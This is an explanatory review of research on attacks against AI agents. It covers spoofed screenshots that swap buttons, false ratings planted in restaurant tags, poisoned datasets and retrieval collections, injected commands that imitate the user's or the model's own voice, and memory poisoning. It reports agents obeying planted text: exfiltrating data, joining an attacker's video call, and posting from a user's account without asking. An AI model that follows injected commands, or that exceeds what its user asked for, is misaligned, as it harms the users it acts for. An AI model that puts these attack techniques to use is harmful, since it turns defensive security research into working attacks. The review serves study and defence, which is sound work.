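*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms how an agent can misuse its authority without receiving any injected instruction. In their version of the confused deputy, the agent chooses an action that would be acceptable if its view of the screen were accurate, but its click lands on something else.

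The definition starts with the screenshot that the model perceives, $s'$, which may differ from the real display. The model chooses an action $a = f_{\mathrm{LLM}}(s')$, such as a click at certain coordinates, to press the element $e_{\mathrm{perceived}}$. On the real display, the same coordinates belong to $e_{\mathrm{actual}}$. A visual confused deputy event occurs when $e_{\mathrm{actual}} \neq e_{\mathrm{perceived}}$. This covers any misdirected click, including a harmless one. A misdirected click becomes a serious security problem when $e_{\mathrm{actual}}$ carries out a privileged operation.

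Liu and colleagues name three causes. The model may misjudge where an element is, with no attacker involved. Someone may alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen may change between the screenshot and the click. Jones and colleagues also describe the third cause as a confused-deputy condition, because the agent acts with the user's full privileges and the system has no secure way to determine where an action came from.

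To demonstrate the second cause, Liu and colleagues built a dashboard for a security team. One button acknowledges an alert, which is routine, and another resets credentials, which only an administrator should do. Their attack assumes that the software running the agent has been compromised, for example through a malicious tool. The compromised software swaps the images of the two buttons in the screenshot, so a model that chooses to acknowledge the alert will give the coordinates of the real reset button. The screen contains no instruction to reset anything, and every label is genuine.

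The demonstration used a script instead of a language model. The script altered the screenshot and clicked where a model would be expected to click, and the reset dialogue opened. This confirms that a click there has the privileged effect, but how often a real agent would click there remains untested. Liu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents missed their target in 56.7% of actions, and argue that the attack would be hard to distinguish from such mistakes. But an agent that misses so often would also miss the swapped button much of the time. The clicking-accuracy figures they cite come from older models and give some reason to expect improvement. On one test of professional software, GPT-4o scored 0.8% and a later specialist model scored 43.6%.

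An attacker who controls the agent's software could also send the harmful click directly, without deceiving the model. Anthropic made a similar objection to Preamble's attack. The swap mainly helps the attacker avoid detection. The log will show a matching screenshot and click, so an investigator would need a separate record of the real display to detect it. The definition is more useful for the other two causes, which require no control over the agent's software. Liu and colleagues also propose a guardrail outside the agent that checks its clicks.

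### Which attacks carry a command

The table sorts the main cases by whether the altered page, image or screen contains an instruction.

| Case | What the attacker adds or changes | Does it carry a command? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden markup | Text in page code that people do not see | Yes |
| Sponsored page for AI visitors | Advertising that ordinary browsers do not receive | No |
| Pop-ups | An instruction to click, presented as part of the user's task | Yes, along with a false appearance |
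| VPI-Bench | A visible instruction in an advertisement, message or email | Yes |
| Notification read by the agent | A message telling the agent to believe that its task is finished | Borderline |
| Notification that arrives before the agent acts | The screen on which the action takes effect | Not needed for the action to go wrong |
| Faint or corner text | Words that the agent can read and the user cannot | If the attacker writes one |
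| False login screen | A copy of a real app's screen | No |
| Swapped buttons | The positions of two genuine buttons | No |
| Image patch without words | A visual pattern designed to produce a chosen output | Borderline |

Pop-ups could belong in either group, because they both give an order and imitate a button. Zhang, Yu and Yang separated these effects by removing all the text. Agents clicked the blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps in every setting, compared with 62 to 93% when the text was present, so the words, including the false link to the user's task, caused nearly all the clicks. Telling the agent to ignore clicking instructions on the screen lowered the rate for one OSWorld agent from 93% to 52%, which means some agents still obeyed the pop-ups after being told not to.

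The notification's message is harder to classify. It is phrased as an instruction to the agent, but its effect depends on a false claim about the task, which an agent could accept even if it refused the instruction. Notifications can also cause harm without being read. According to Chen, Hu and colleagues, they cover about 13% of a phone's screen and often hide search bars and buttons. In one agent using GLM-4V-Plus, the notification's text never misled the model, but task success still fell from 20% to 11%. The researchers suggest that the notification covered things the agent needed.

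*AgentHijack* (2026) studies image patches that contain no explicit language but, when placed on a web page, can make a model produce a particular output, which the agent's software then executes as an action. The attacker chooses that action as precisely as with a written instruction, but neither a person looking at the patch nor a filter that searches for suspicious sentences would find a command. *AgentHijack* separately measures whether the model produces the intended text, whether the agent's software accepts it as an action, and whether the action has the intended effect, because an attack can fail at any of these points.

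## False information that gives no command

The copied WeChat login screen deceived every agent without giving any of them a command. False text can do the same if the agent believes it. The agent still pursues its user's goal and reasons soundly, but from a false premise. These are the clearest cases of perception hijacking on its own, because the attacker does not change the agent's goal or instructions.

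### The restaurant example

In the noodle example, the user wants mild noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates Honest Bowl 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9. The owner of Attacker Noodles cannot change these ratings but writes the tags on its listing. Kariyappa and colleagues compare two attacks that use those tags.

The guardrail that blocks the explicit command is a second language model. It reads the user's request, the recent history and the proposed tool call, and rejects calls that the user did not authorise or that result from instructions in a tool's output. A tag that imitates a system message and orders the agent to ignore other restaurants appears in that history, where the guardrail can read it.

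The false claim of a 4.9 rating is also in the history, but the guardrail approves the order because it would be the right choice if the claim were true. The paper defines a success predicate $J_g(\tilde{\tau})$, which equals 1 when the altered run $\tilde{\tau}$ achieves the attacker's goal $g$. The goal of both attacks is an order that the guardrail approves, but the predicate is 0 for the command and 1 for the claim.

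The platform's figure of 3.9 is still in the listing, so the agent has evidence against the tag. If the listing identified who wrote each part, the agent could dismiss the tag, because a restaurant does not set its own platform rating. Kariyappa and colleagues call this missing information the agent perception gap. Tool responses rarely identify who produced each part or what kind of information that part should contain. People who read news sites learn to give an advertisement less weight than the article beside it, but an agent that receives both as one run of text has to infer which is which from the wording. This is hardest when the tool's output format did not appear in the agent's training.

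An attacker exploits the gap through provenance overreach, in which content from one source includes a claim that should come only from a more authoritative source. The agent then forms a false picture of its environment and acts on it, which is called state corruption. Role confusion requires text that imitates the user or the model's own reasoning, but here the text can look like data throughout.

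A source overreaches when it makes a claim it has no authority to make, even if the claim is true. A restaurant's tag is the wrong place to report a new rating of 4.9, even if the platform has just raised the rating to that figure. An owner who tags very spicy noodles as mild is lying but stays within their authority, because the tags are for describing the food. The user still gets the wrong meal. Kariyappa and colleagues accept that their defence, PIPES, can let a false value through if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted.

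The noodle errand is an illustration, but the researchers also tested this kind of guardrail on delivery, in-store and travel tasks. Attackers got past it in 29 to 50% of cases when the agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, and in 20 to 32% when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The attackers had up to ten attempts per case and, unlike a real restaurant owner, could read the reasoning of both the agent and the guardrail.

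### Attacks by content

Lies told within a source's own authority belong to a broader category that Schlichtkrull (2025) defines in *Attacks by Content*. An attack by content subverts an agent with biased, misleading or false information instead of the malicious instructions used in prompt injection. Schlichtkrull sorts attacks by whether the attacker addresses the model directly or leaves material for it to find, and by whether the attacker's material contains instructions or data. Earlier research had covered direct instructions, direct persuasion (such as a sentimental story that coaxes a model into breaking its rules) and indirect instructions. Attacks by content are the remaining combination, data that the agent finds for itself.

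In one of the paper's examples, an agent is looking for a cheap flight. A website offers tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. That is an instruction, and a filter could look for it. Another website also charges £100 but promises to refund 90% after three days. If the promise is true, the ticket costs £10 and the agent should buy it, but if the seller is lying, the same promise is an attack. The promise involves no overreach, since sellers are the normal source for their own refund terms, and the agent can't tell from the wording whether it is false. Schlichtkrull therefore argues that an agent needs outside evidence about the claim and the seller, much as a human fact-checker does.

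Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with help from Claude Opus 4, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a research agent has found a misleading document and must decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The 19 models included 89% of the documents on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 62%, and three models reached 98%. The topic made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents but accepted all ten on charity. Every other model also accepted all ten charity documents, except DeepSeek R1, which accepted nine. Charity scams may be especially hard to check because users want to give quickly after a disaster, before reliable evidence appears online.

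These rates probably overstate how gullible the models were. Every document in the test was an attack, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the results don't measure how well a model distinguishes good documents from bad. The agent also could not look anything up. When Schlichtkrull supplied a sentence refuting the document, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 45%. Adding a warning about the source lowered it to 7%. But Schlichtkrull had prepared the refutations and warnings in advance, and a working agent would have to find such evidence itself. According to the paper, the best automated fact-checking systems of the time were 60 to 65% accurate on real-world claims.

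*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports a more demanding test, in which agents had to find the false material themselves and build on it. The researchers altered copies of real datasets on five topics and placed them on sites where scientists share data. One dataset, on traffic stops in Philadelphia, ended in mid-2018, so they added invented stops up to the end of 2024 that showed a trend in how often police stopped Black drivers. Each copy came with a description that argued for the false conclusion but gave the agent no instructions. One researcher altered the data and another independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset.

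Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running 2026 models, carried out 450 of these research tasks. They retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of runs, and in just under half of all runs they reported the false conclusion without any caveat. They flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs. The attack succeeded completely in 62% of runs against Gemini CLI, 55% against Claude Code and 31% against Codex. Whether the altered data contradicted or exaggerated the original finding made no significant difference. When the research request was more critical, the attack succeeded less often but the agents were no better at detecting it, apparently because the request changed which datasets they picked up rather than how well they judged them.

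Some agents that had both versions questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset and accepted the fake. For one topic, the planted description criticized the original study's methods, which may partly explain this. One agent went beyond the description and called the fake a pre-registered study, meaning that its researchers had published their plan in advance. The agents used a search tool that Gyevnár and colleagues had built, which listed the team's private copies alongside public datasets, so the 84% retrieval rate may be higher than an attacker could expect on the open web. Still, the results show that reading more sources does not reliably stop an agent from accepting a false one.

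### Slanted wording, authority and order

An attacker may not even need a false statement. Semantic manipulation, the second of six classes in Franklin and colleagues' *AI Agent Traps*, targets an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands". Its main type uses emotional or authoritative language to bias the agent's conclusions. For example, a web page might keep calling a product the industry standard so that an agent summarising the page repeats the praise.

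The other two types fit the class less well. One does involve commands, because it disguises harmful instructions as a training exercise or security test to get them past a model that checks them. The other, "persona hyperstition", is a feedback loop in which descriptions of a model's personality circulate online, return to the model through search or training, and shape its behavior. Franklin and colleagues suggest that this arguably happened when xAI's Grok identified itself in strange ways in July 2025.

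Their evidence on the effect of wording comes partly from *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025), which tested six models on 300 simple comparisons with known answers. Each model had to say whether one person had spent more time or money than another, less, or the same amount. The researchers then changed the wording but not the quantities, for instance by asking whether someone had spent "more" or by remarking that they often did. Models became more likely to give the answer that matched the word in the prompt. They rarely answered "equal" by mistake after neutral wording, but when the prompt contained that word, they gave that answer in up to 94% of the cases where it was wrong.

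This is weak evidence about attacks on agents. The slanted word was in the question, not in a document an agent had found, and in the main test the models had to answer in one word. Letting them reason step by step reduced the effect, and agents normally reason before acting. Larger models were generally less affected, though they were more sensitive to "equal" than to "more". An experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), which Franklin and colleagues also cite, is closer to an agent's work. Shopping agents that had first read traumatic stories chose less nutritious groceries within the same budget.

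The evidence on authority is more about a text's named source than its tone. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on contested topics. They repeated each statement under ten conditions, either naming no source or attributing it to another model or to a person from a particular country. Attribution to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". An attacker could exploit this by attributing a text to a false source. But the experiment measured opinions on politics and health, and did not test whether a confident tone makes a false claim more believable.

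Shopping experiments come closer to that question and provide the best evidence on the effect of order. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied prices and reviews, and added labels at random to separate the effects of labels and positions from the products' own merits. The agents favoured products labelled "Overall Pick" and avoided those labelled "Sponsored", and every model preferred the top row.

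To measure these preferences, the researchers used a standard model of choice. Each product $j$ has a score $U_j$, to which its price, rating, labels and position all contribute, and the agent chooses it with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score. If two products are identical except that one sits directly above the other, the agent is about 3.4 times ($e^{1.224}$) as likely to choose the upper one. The figure is about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot. The bias also varied between versions. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had preferred the bottom row, so a seller who paid for the best position could lose the benefit with the next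 update.

The order in which an agent receives offers can matter more than where they appear on a page. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. All the models they tested tended strongly to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. Franklin and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models use information better when it is at the start or end of a long input than when it is in the middle.

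Most experiments on slanted wording, authority and order show that models have biases an attacker could exploit, but few include an attack on an agent doing a task for a user. Franklin wrote in a comment on X, quoted by The Decoder, that every type of trap "has documented proof-of-concept attacks", which is too strong for these cases.

### Where persuasion becomes an attack

Businesses have ordinary reasons to exploit the same biases. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller rewrite product descriptions using competitors' sales data. One round of rewriting significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. They treat this as a seller's strategy, not as an attack. In Bansal and colleagues' market, a restaurant can also benefit from a bias without attacking the agent, by replying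 first.

An agent has to use what it reads, so Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug" and says the difficulty is knowing what not to be persuaded by.

Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish passive adversarial examples, which an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations, from active traps, which someone builds to exploit the agent. A satirical article that an agent takes literally is a passive example, while the 4.9 tag is an active trap. They want the distinction partly for legal reasons. If a compromised agent commits a financial crime, it is unclear whether the agent's operator, the model's developer or the website's owner should be liable, and a website built to take control of the agent is in a different position from one that merely confused it.

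Schlichtkrull makes finer distinctions of the same kind, separating rumours, satire, disinformation and "botbait", the paper's term for disinformation aimed specifically at AI agents. An early form of botbait appeared on eBay when resellers were charging up to $9,000 for a scarce graphics card. People posted fake listings with a warning to human readers not to buy, hoping that automated buyers would miss it. Their intention is unusually clear because they stated it in the listings. A rewritten product description is harder to classify, since the seller designed it to influence agents but may not have written anything untrue.

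Purpose is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but it does not help an agent decide what to believe. Franklin and colleagues concede that traps can be indistinguishable from harmless persuasion. A bad purchase also does not prove that anyone interfered. In another of Allouah and colleagues' tests, one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, and GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time. Newer models did better, but an investigator would still need to rule out a mistake.

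Provenance overreach is easier to check because the checker only needs to know who wrote each part of a response and what that source may establish, without judging motive or truth. This test catches the 4.9 tag but would miss the false refund promise and most slanted wording, because in those cases the source keeps to its own subject.

OpenAI applies the term "prompt injection" to some attacks that work through false information. Its advice to users describes an email containing misinformation that tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through pretexts and false trust. The company writes that spotting these attacks becomes as difficult for a filter as detecting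 a lie, often without the necessary context.

One such attack, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, combined false claims with instructions. An email written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring listed plausible office tasks and stated that the user's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve and process employee profiles. It then told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

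## Injected commands that the agent takes for its user's

ChatGPT received the email about employee profiles as data, but in some tests it carried out the instructions in the email. Surveys of agent security describe what attackers gain from such commands, and in experiments from 2026, researchers examined the models' internal states to find out why the commands work.

### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

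*AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes two prominent forms of prompt injection, taken from a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the agent's original instruction. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal instructions its developer meant to keep hidden. A leaked prompt can expose proprietary knowledge. If the agent retrieves documents from a company's systems, the leak may also reveal how those systems are built and which internal services the agent calls.

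*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies goal hijacking as a security threat because it makes the model produce the wrong output, and prompt leakage as a privacy threat because it exposes information.

The two forms are harder to separate when the attacker is an outsider. Unlike someone typing into a chatbot, an outsider who plants text on a web page does not see the reply, so they must also make the agent send the leaked instructions somewhere. The user never asked the agent to do that, so an outsider who wants a hidden prompt usually has to hijack the agent's goal as well.

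These definitions describe the outcome of an attack but not why the model follows the injected command. Role labels do not fully separate instructions from data, so the model must sometimes rely on other cues to tell them apart.

### How a model judges who is speaking

Ye and colleagues propose that an agent judges whether a command comes from its user by how the text sounds. They give two reasons why an agent might ignore a command on a web page. It may perceive the page as tool output, and therefore as data, whatever the page contains, or it may recognise the command as a type of attack it met in training. Only an agent that perceives roles correctly would also resist new kinds of attack. Ye and colleagues believe that current models rely on recognising known attacks, partly because human testers routinely succeed in attacking models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

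To check this, they needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from that state. Real conversations would make poor training data because messages labelled as the user's nearly always sound like a user too, so the probe might learn to detect the style rather than the label.

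Ye and colleagues solved this by keeping the text identical. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary text, none of it written as instructions or dialogue, and placed every passage under each of five role labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They added filler so that a token's position would not give away its label, then trained a probe at each layer to identify the label from a token's hidden state. The probe could therefore learn only how the label itself changes the hidden state.

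For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, Userness is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role:

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t).$$

Toolness is the corresponding probability for the tool role. A token with high Userness has a hidden state like the ones a genuine user label produces.

The probes also recognised roles in real conversations, which they had not seen in training, even when the labels were removed. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% on the measure for reasoning with the right label and 83% with no label. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, those passages still scored 85%.

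In the test closest to agent hijacking, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and measured the Userness of the users' messages, first under the correct label and then with everything relabelled as tool output. If labels determined how a model perceives text, Userness would have dropped to about zero after the relabelling.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
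|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Relabelling lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, a much smaller effect than that of style. A command on a web page can therefore register as the user's because it is phrased like a user's request. However, a probe is separate from the model, so a high score does not establish that the model acts on the role it seems to have assigned.

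### From role confusion to hijacking

Ye and colleagues therefore tested whether Userness predicts what an agent does. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a Wikipedia article whose page code contained an injected command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They kept the command's wording fixed and wrote 212 versions of the text around it, some of which attributed the command to the user, some to a tool and some to nobody. They ran 1,000 attempts with randomly drawn combinations of version and article, and measured Userness only on the words of the command.

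The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest, with an almost steady rise in between. The researchers could compute the score before the model began its response, so it works as a prediction of whether the attack will succeed. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Among those versions alone, the ones with higher Userness still succeeded more often, so the score reflects more than whether the text names the user.

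A separate diagnostic attack used text that imitated a trusted role, the model's own reasoning. Ordinary injected commands succeeded against an agent in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding the imitation raised success to 56 to 70%. When the researchers reworded the imitations in chat tests, keeping their arguments but removing their style, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

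The rewording is good evidence that style causes these attacks to succeed, because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument. The evidence that style works by changing the role the model perceives is more indirect. Rewording a passage may also change other things in the model, and in the 1,000 attempts, the surrounding text might have raised Userness and compliance separately. Ye and colleagues call role confusion a causal driver of attacks, but in these experiments they manipulated the text and only measured the internal role.

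The range of models is also narrow. The probes covered four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, the one easiest to hijack with ordinary commands. The rise from 2% to 70% may differ in a model that resists most such commands.

### Tests on newer models

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, confirm that leading commercial models also have this problem. They study role spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates the user to control the model. Their injected text imitated both a user's request and the formatting around a user's message. They tested it in the office tasks of AgentDojo, a simulated environment for prompt injection experiments.

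They also gave each model the same malicious tasks as direct requests from the user. This comparison matters because a model may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks for it. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when the user asked and 47.8% when the request was injected. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer of the tasks, but no fewer when the request was injected (29.7%) than when the user asked (28.6%). Across six models, the rate for injected requests was between 63% and 104% of the rate for direct requests.

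In a simpler test, the attacker's tasks came from the same pool of everyday tasks as the user's, such as forwarding an email, so the models had little reason to refuse them. The attack succeeded 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time on every other model. In AgentDojo, the researchers let the attacker insert any characters into a tool's output, including characters that some real tools would filter out. The results are therefore a better measure of whether models can identify the speaker unaided than of how well finished products would resist the attack.

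Edelman and colleagues found that models use both content and formatting to determine roles, which contradicts the idea that they use style alone. The weight given to each cue differs between models and may change with the context. The researchers showed models conversations and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. In some conversations, a tool message contained text that sounded like someone else but had no false formatting. In others, the messages were random web text, which gives no hint of its author, wrapped in false formatting. The content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the formatting did. Content fooled GPT-5.4 more often.

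Chat software marks the start of each message with special tokens that it never produces from ordinary text, so a model can reliably tell whose message it is reading by looking back to the last of these tokens. Edelman and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn this because style and formatting nearly always give the right answer in ordinary training data. They also found that training Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of false cue gave little protection against the other.

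Position also affects which instruction a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that conflicted, for instance about how to name a data field. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction arrived. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, and 23 to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

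The system label should give an instruction more authority than a user's, but it did not reliably make models follow the instruction. Laddha and colleagues placed an operator's policy first in the conversation, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model they tested followed the policy less often when it was in the system message. Style cannot explain these differences, since the wording was the same. Ye and colleagues' account gives style the main role but leaves room for position, because they had already found that text registers less strongly as system text the later it appears. The results from Laddha and colleagues support Ye and colleagues' broader point that role labels are a weak guide to what a model will do.

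### Perceiving a command and obeying it

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, measured the internal signal and also edited it. They use "role" to mean whether a command is an instruction or data, given what the user asked for. For example, a sum is an instruction when a message asks the model to calculate it, but data when a message asks for a summary of a note containing it. Both messages come from the user, so this role concerns authority more than who is speaking.

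Their probes could tell instructions from data in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 0.924 and 0.918 on the strictest test. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, so guessing would score 0.5. For that test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role from training, so the probe could not rely on punctuation.

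To change a model's behaviour, they calculated a direction $d$ of length one, pointing from the average hidden state for data to the average for instructions. They then took two prompts that called for different tools and replaced the part of one hidden state that lies along $d$ with the corresponding part of the other:

$$h' = h + d\,d^{\top}(h^{D} - h).$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $h^{D}$ is the state taken from the other prompt, and $h'$ is the result. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping the component along $d$ changed the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98% of cases, while swapping everything else changed it in 4 to 7%. In the earlier layers tested, swapping the component along $d$ never changed the choice, although a probe could already read the role there. The model's choice is clearly sensitive to this direction. However, the two prompts differed in the tool they needed,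 not in role, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction to decide whom to obey.

Editing along the role direction $d$ barely changed the success rate of realistic attacks. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, attacks on the same Qwen model succeeded 34.6% of the time without edits, and the rate stayed close to that with them. Yu and colleagues reduced it to 21.2% with a different direction, derived by comparing runs in which the agent was hijacked with runs in which it resisted. These results weaken the case that a single internal role signal determines whether an attack works, but they do not refute Ye and colleagues, who measured a different kind of role in larger and newer models.

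Another steering experiment, on conflicts between the system message and the user, had a larger effect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and that its hidden state encoded which side would win. Editing that signal raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. The result covers only one model and four conflicts about matters such as formatting, and the signal encodes which side will win, not who wrote the text.

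*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) partly supports the role account on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. It adapted the role probe to measure how strongly outside text registers as system text. When attacks were compared with harmless prompts on Qwen, the probe scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. On Gemma, the scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the outside text separated successful attacks better on both models, so role confusion is not the best available predictor.

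There is also evidence that models sometimes notice an attack and comply anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues (2026), who examined 634 turns in which the model encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and compliance in Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect attacks in early layers, but interventions before layer 19 hardly ever changed whether the model complied. Those attacks targeted a customer service chatbot rather than an agent reading outside content, so they are only indirect evidence about agent hijacking.

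If role confusion is the right explanation, prompt-based hijacking is also a failure of perception. The agent misjudges who gave the injected command, just as it misjudges what is on the page when it sees a spoofed button. Imperva's two categories would then be two kinds of perceptual error, rather than one of perception and one of reasoning. Deng and colleagues also classify prompt injection under perception, but only because prompts enter the agent at that stage.

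The study by Dong and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete, since a model that recognises a risk and carries on has perceived at least part of the situation correctly before going wrong. However, a model might recognise that a request is dangerous and still mistakenly attribute it to its user.

### Commands framed as help with the task

An agent may also follow a command because it seems useful for the user's task. *Mind the Web* introduces this attack as task-aligned injection. The attacker presents the command as a suggestion, notice or refinement that will help the agent do the task better, rather than telling the agent to abandon the task.

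The researchers built a website about European cities, posted comments there as an ordinary visitor could, and asked agents to summarise or analyse the site. Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser, joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on, stating that it would get a better summary by doing so. OpenAI's Operator left the site for the BBC's website after reading a false notice that the page was out of date.

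The paper reports success rates of 80 to 100% across nine kinds of attack, several models and four agents. The range covers very different goals, from ending a task early to stealing passwords, and does not show how much the helpful framing contributed. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

Task-aligned injection is a borderline case between commanding an agent and misleading it. The notice that sent Operator to the BBC made a false claim about the page and also told the agent where to go. The claim alone would have been closer to state corruption, and the direction alone would have been an ordinary injected command. The notice was in a comment that posed as a system note, so role confusion may have played a part, but the attack does not depend on it. A person who reads that a page has moved will often follow the link, even knowing that the website wrote the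 notice. An agent that always identified the speaker correctly could do the same, because websites often give honest directions of this kind.

In another demonstration, a user who was logged in to the site asked Operator for a summary, adding that they were going for coffee and that it should handle the job "end-to-end". A planted comment led Operator to post an embarrassing remark from the user's account without asking first. According to *Mind the Web*, the agent treated the post as part of the summarisation task and did not warn of a possible injection. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post anything without confirmation when the user did not ask for the job to be handled end-to-end. The user's broad wording had left it unclear which actions the task included, and the attacker used the comment to add one.

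## Poisoned memory and retrieved documents

The planted comment made Operator post a remark just after the agent read it, but an agent that stores information can also act on planted text long after reading it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which a marketing page leads an assistant to remember that its user prefers Brand X drinks. When the user later asks for help with shopping, the assistant favours that brand.

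A filter that checks only the current input would miss the attack in the later session, because the marketing page is gone and the context holds an ordinary request and a note about the user's taste. Detecting the attack would require knowing that the note came from the page, not the user.

Such cases are hard to classify as either perception hijacking or prompt-based hijacking. The agent perceives the false preference, saves it, and later retrieves it as something it appears to know. Imperva lists memory poisoning under prompt-based hijacking, but the saved note need not contain a command. Perception hijacking doesn't fit well either, because the agent sees the shop accurately when it picks the drink. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so they treat it as trusted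 knowledge.

### Document collections and internal memory

A retrieval collection is a set of documents that the agent searches, such as a company's manuals. Internal memory holds records of the agent's own past sessions. To search either one, many systems convert each text and the user's request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then add the few texts closest to the request to the model's context. Answering from texts found this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

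| | Retrieval collection | Internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must be able to write | A document in the collection, or in a public source that feeds it | Material the agent meets during a task, which the agent or its memory software then saves |
| What triggers the effect | A question close enough in meaning for the search to return the document | A later task that brings up the record, or any new session if the agent loads its memory at the start |
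| How long it lasts | Until someone removes the document | Until someone deletes the record and any copies the agent has made |

Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which agents write to memory. An agent may save something because a text tells it to, or because its system prompt has a standing instruction to keep useful information. It may summarise a long session when the context fills up. It may also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which is the riskiest kind of entry because the agent later follows its steps. Only the first route requires the attacker to give a command, since a plausible statement can be enough for the other three.

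### Poisoned document collections

Attackers need to plant very few documents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five documents in a collection of over 10,000. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, planting five texts per question. A system using GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer to 77–98% of the questions. A large collection offers little protection because the search returns only the five closest texts, and the attacker writes the planted ones to match the question.

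The choice of model makes more difference. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models. The attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. *DenialRAG* (2026), which tested attacks that plant a single document, also found large differences among eight models, and no attack was the most effective against all of them.

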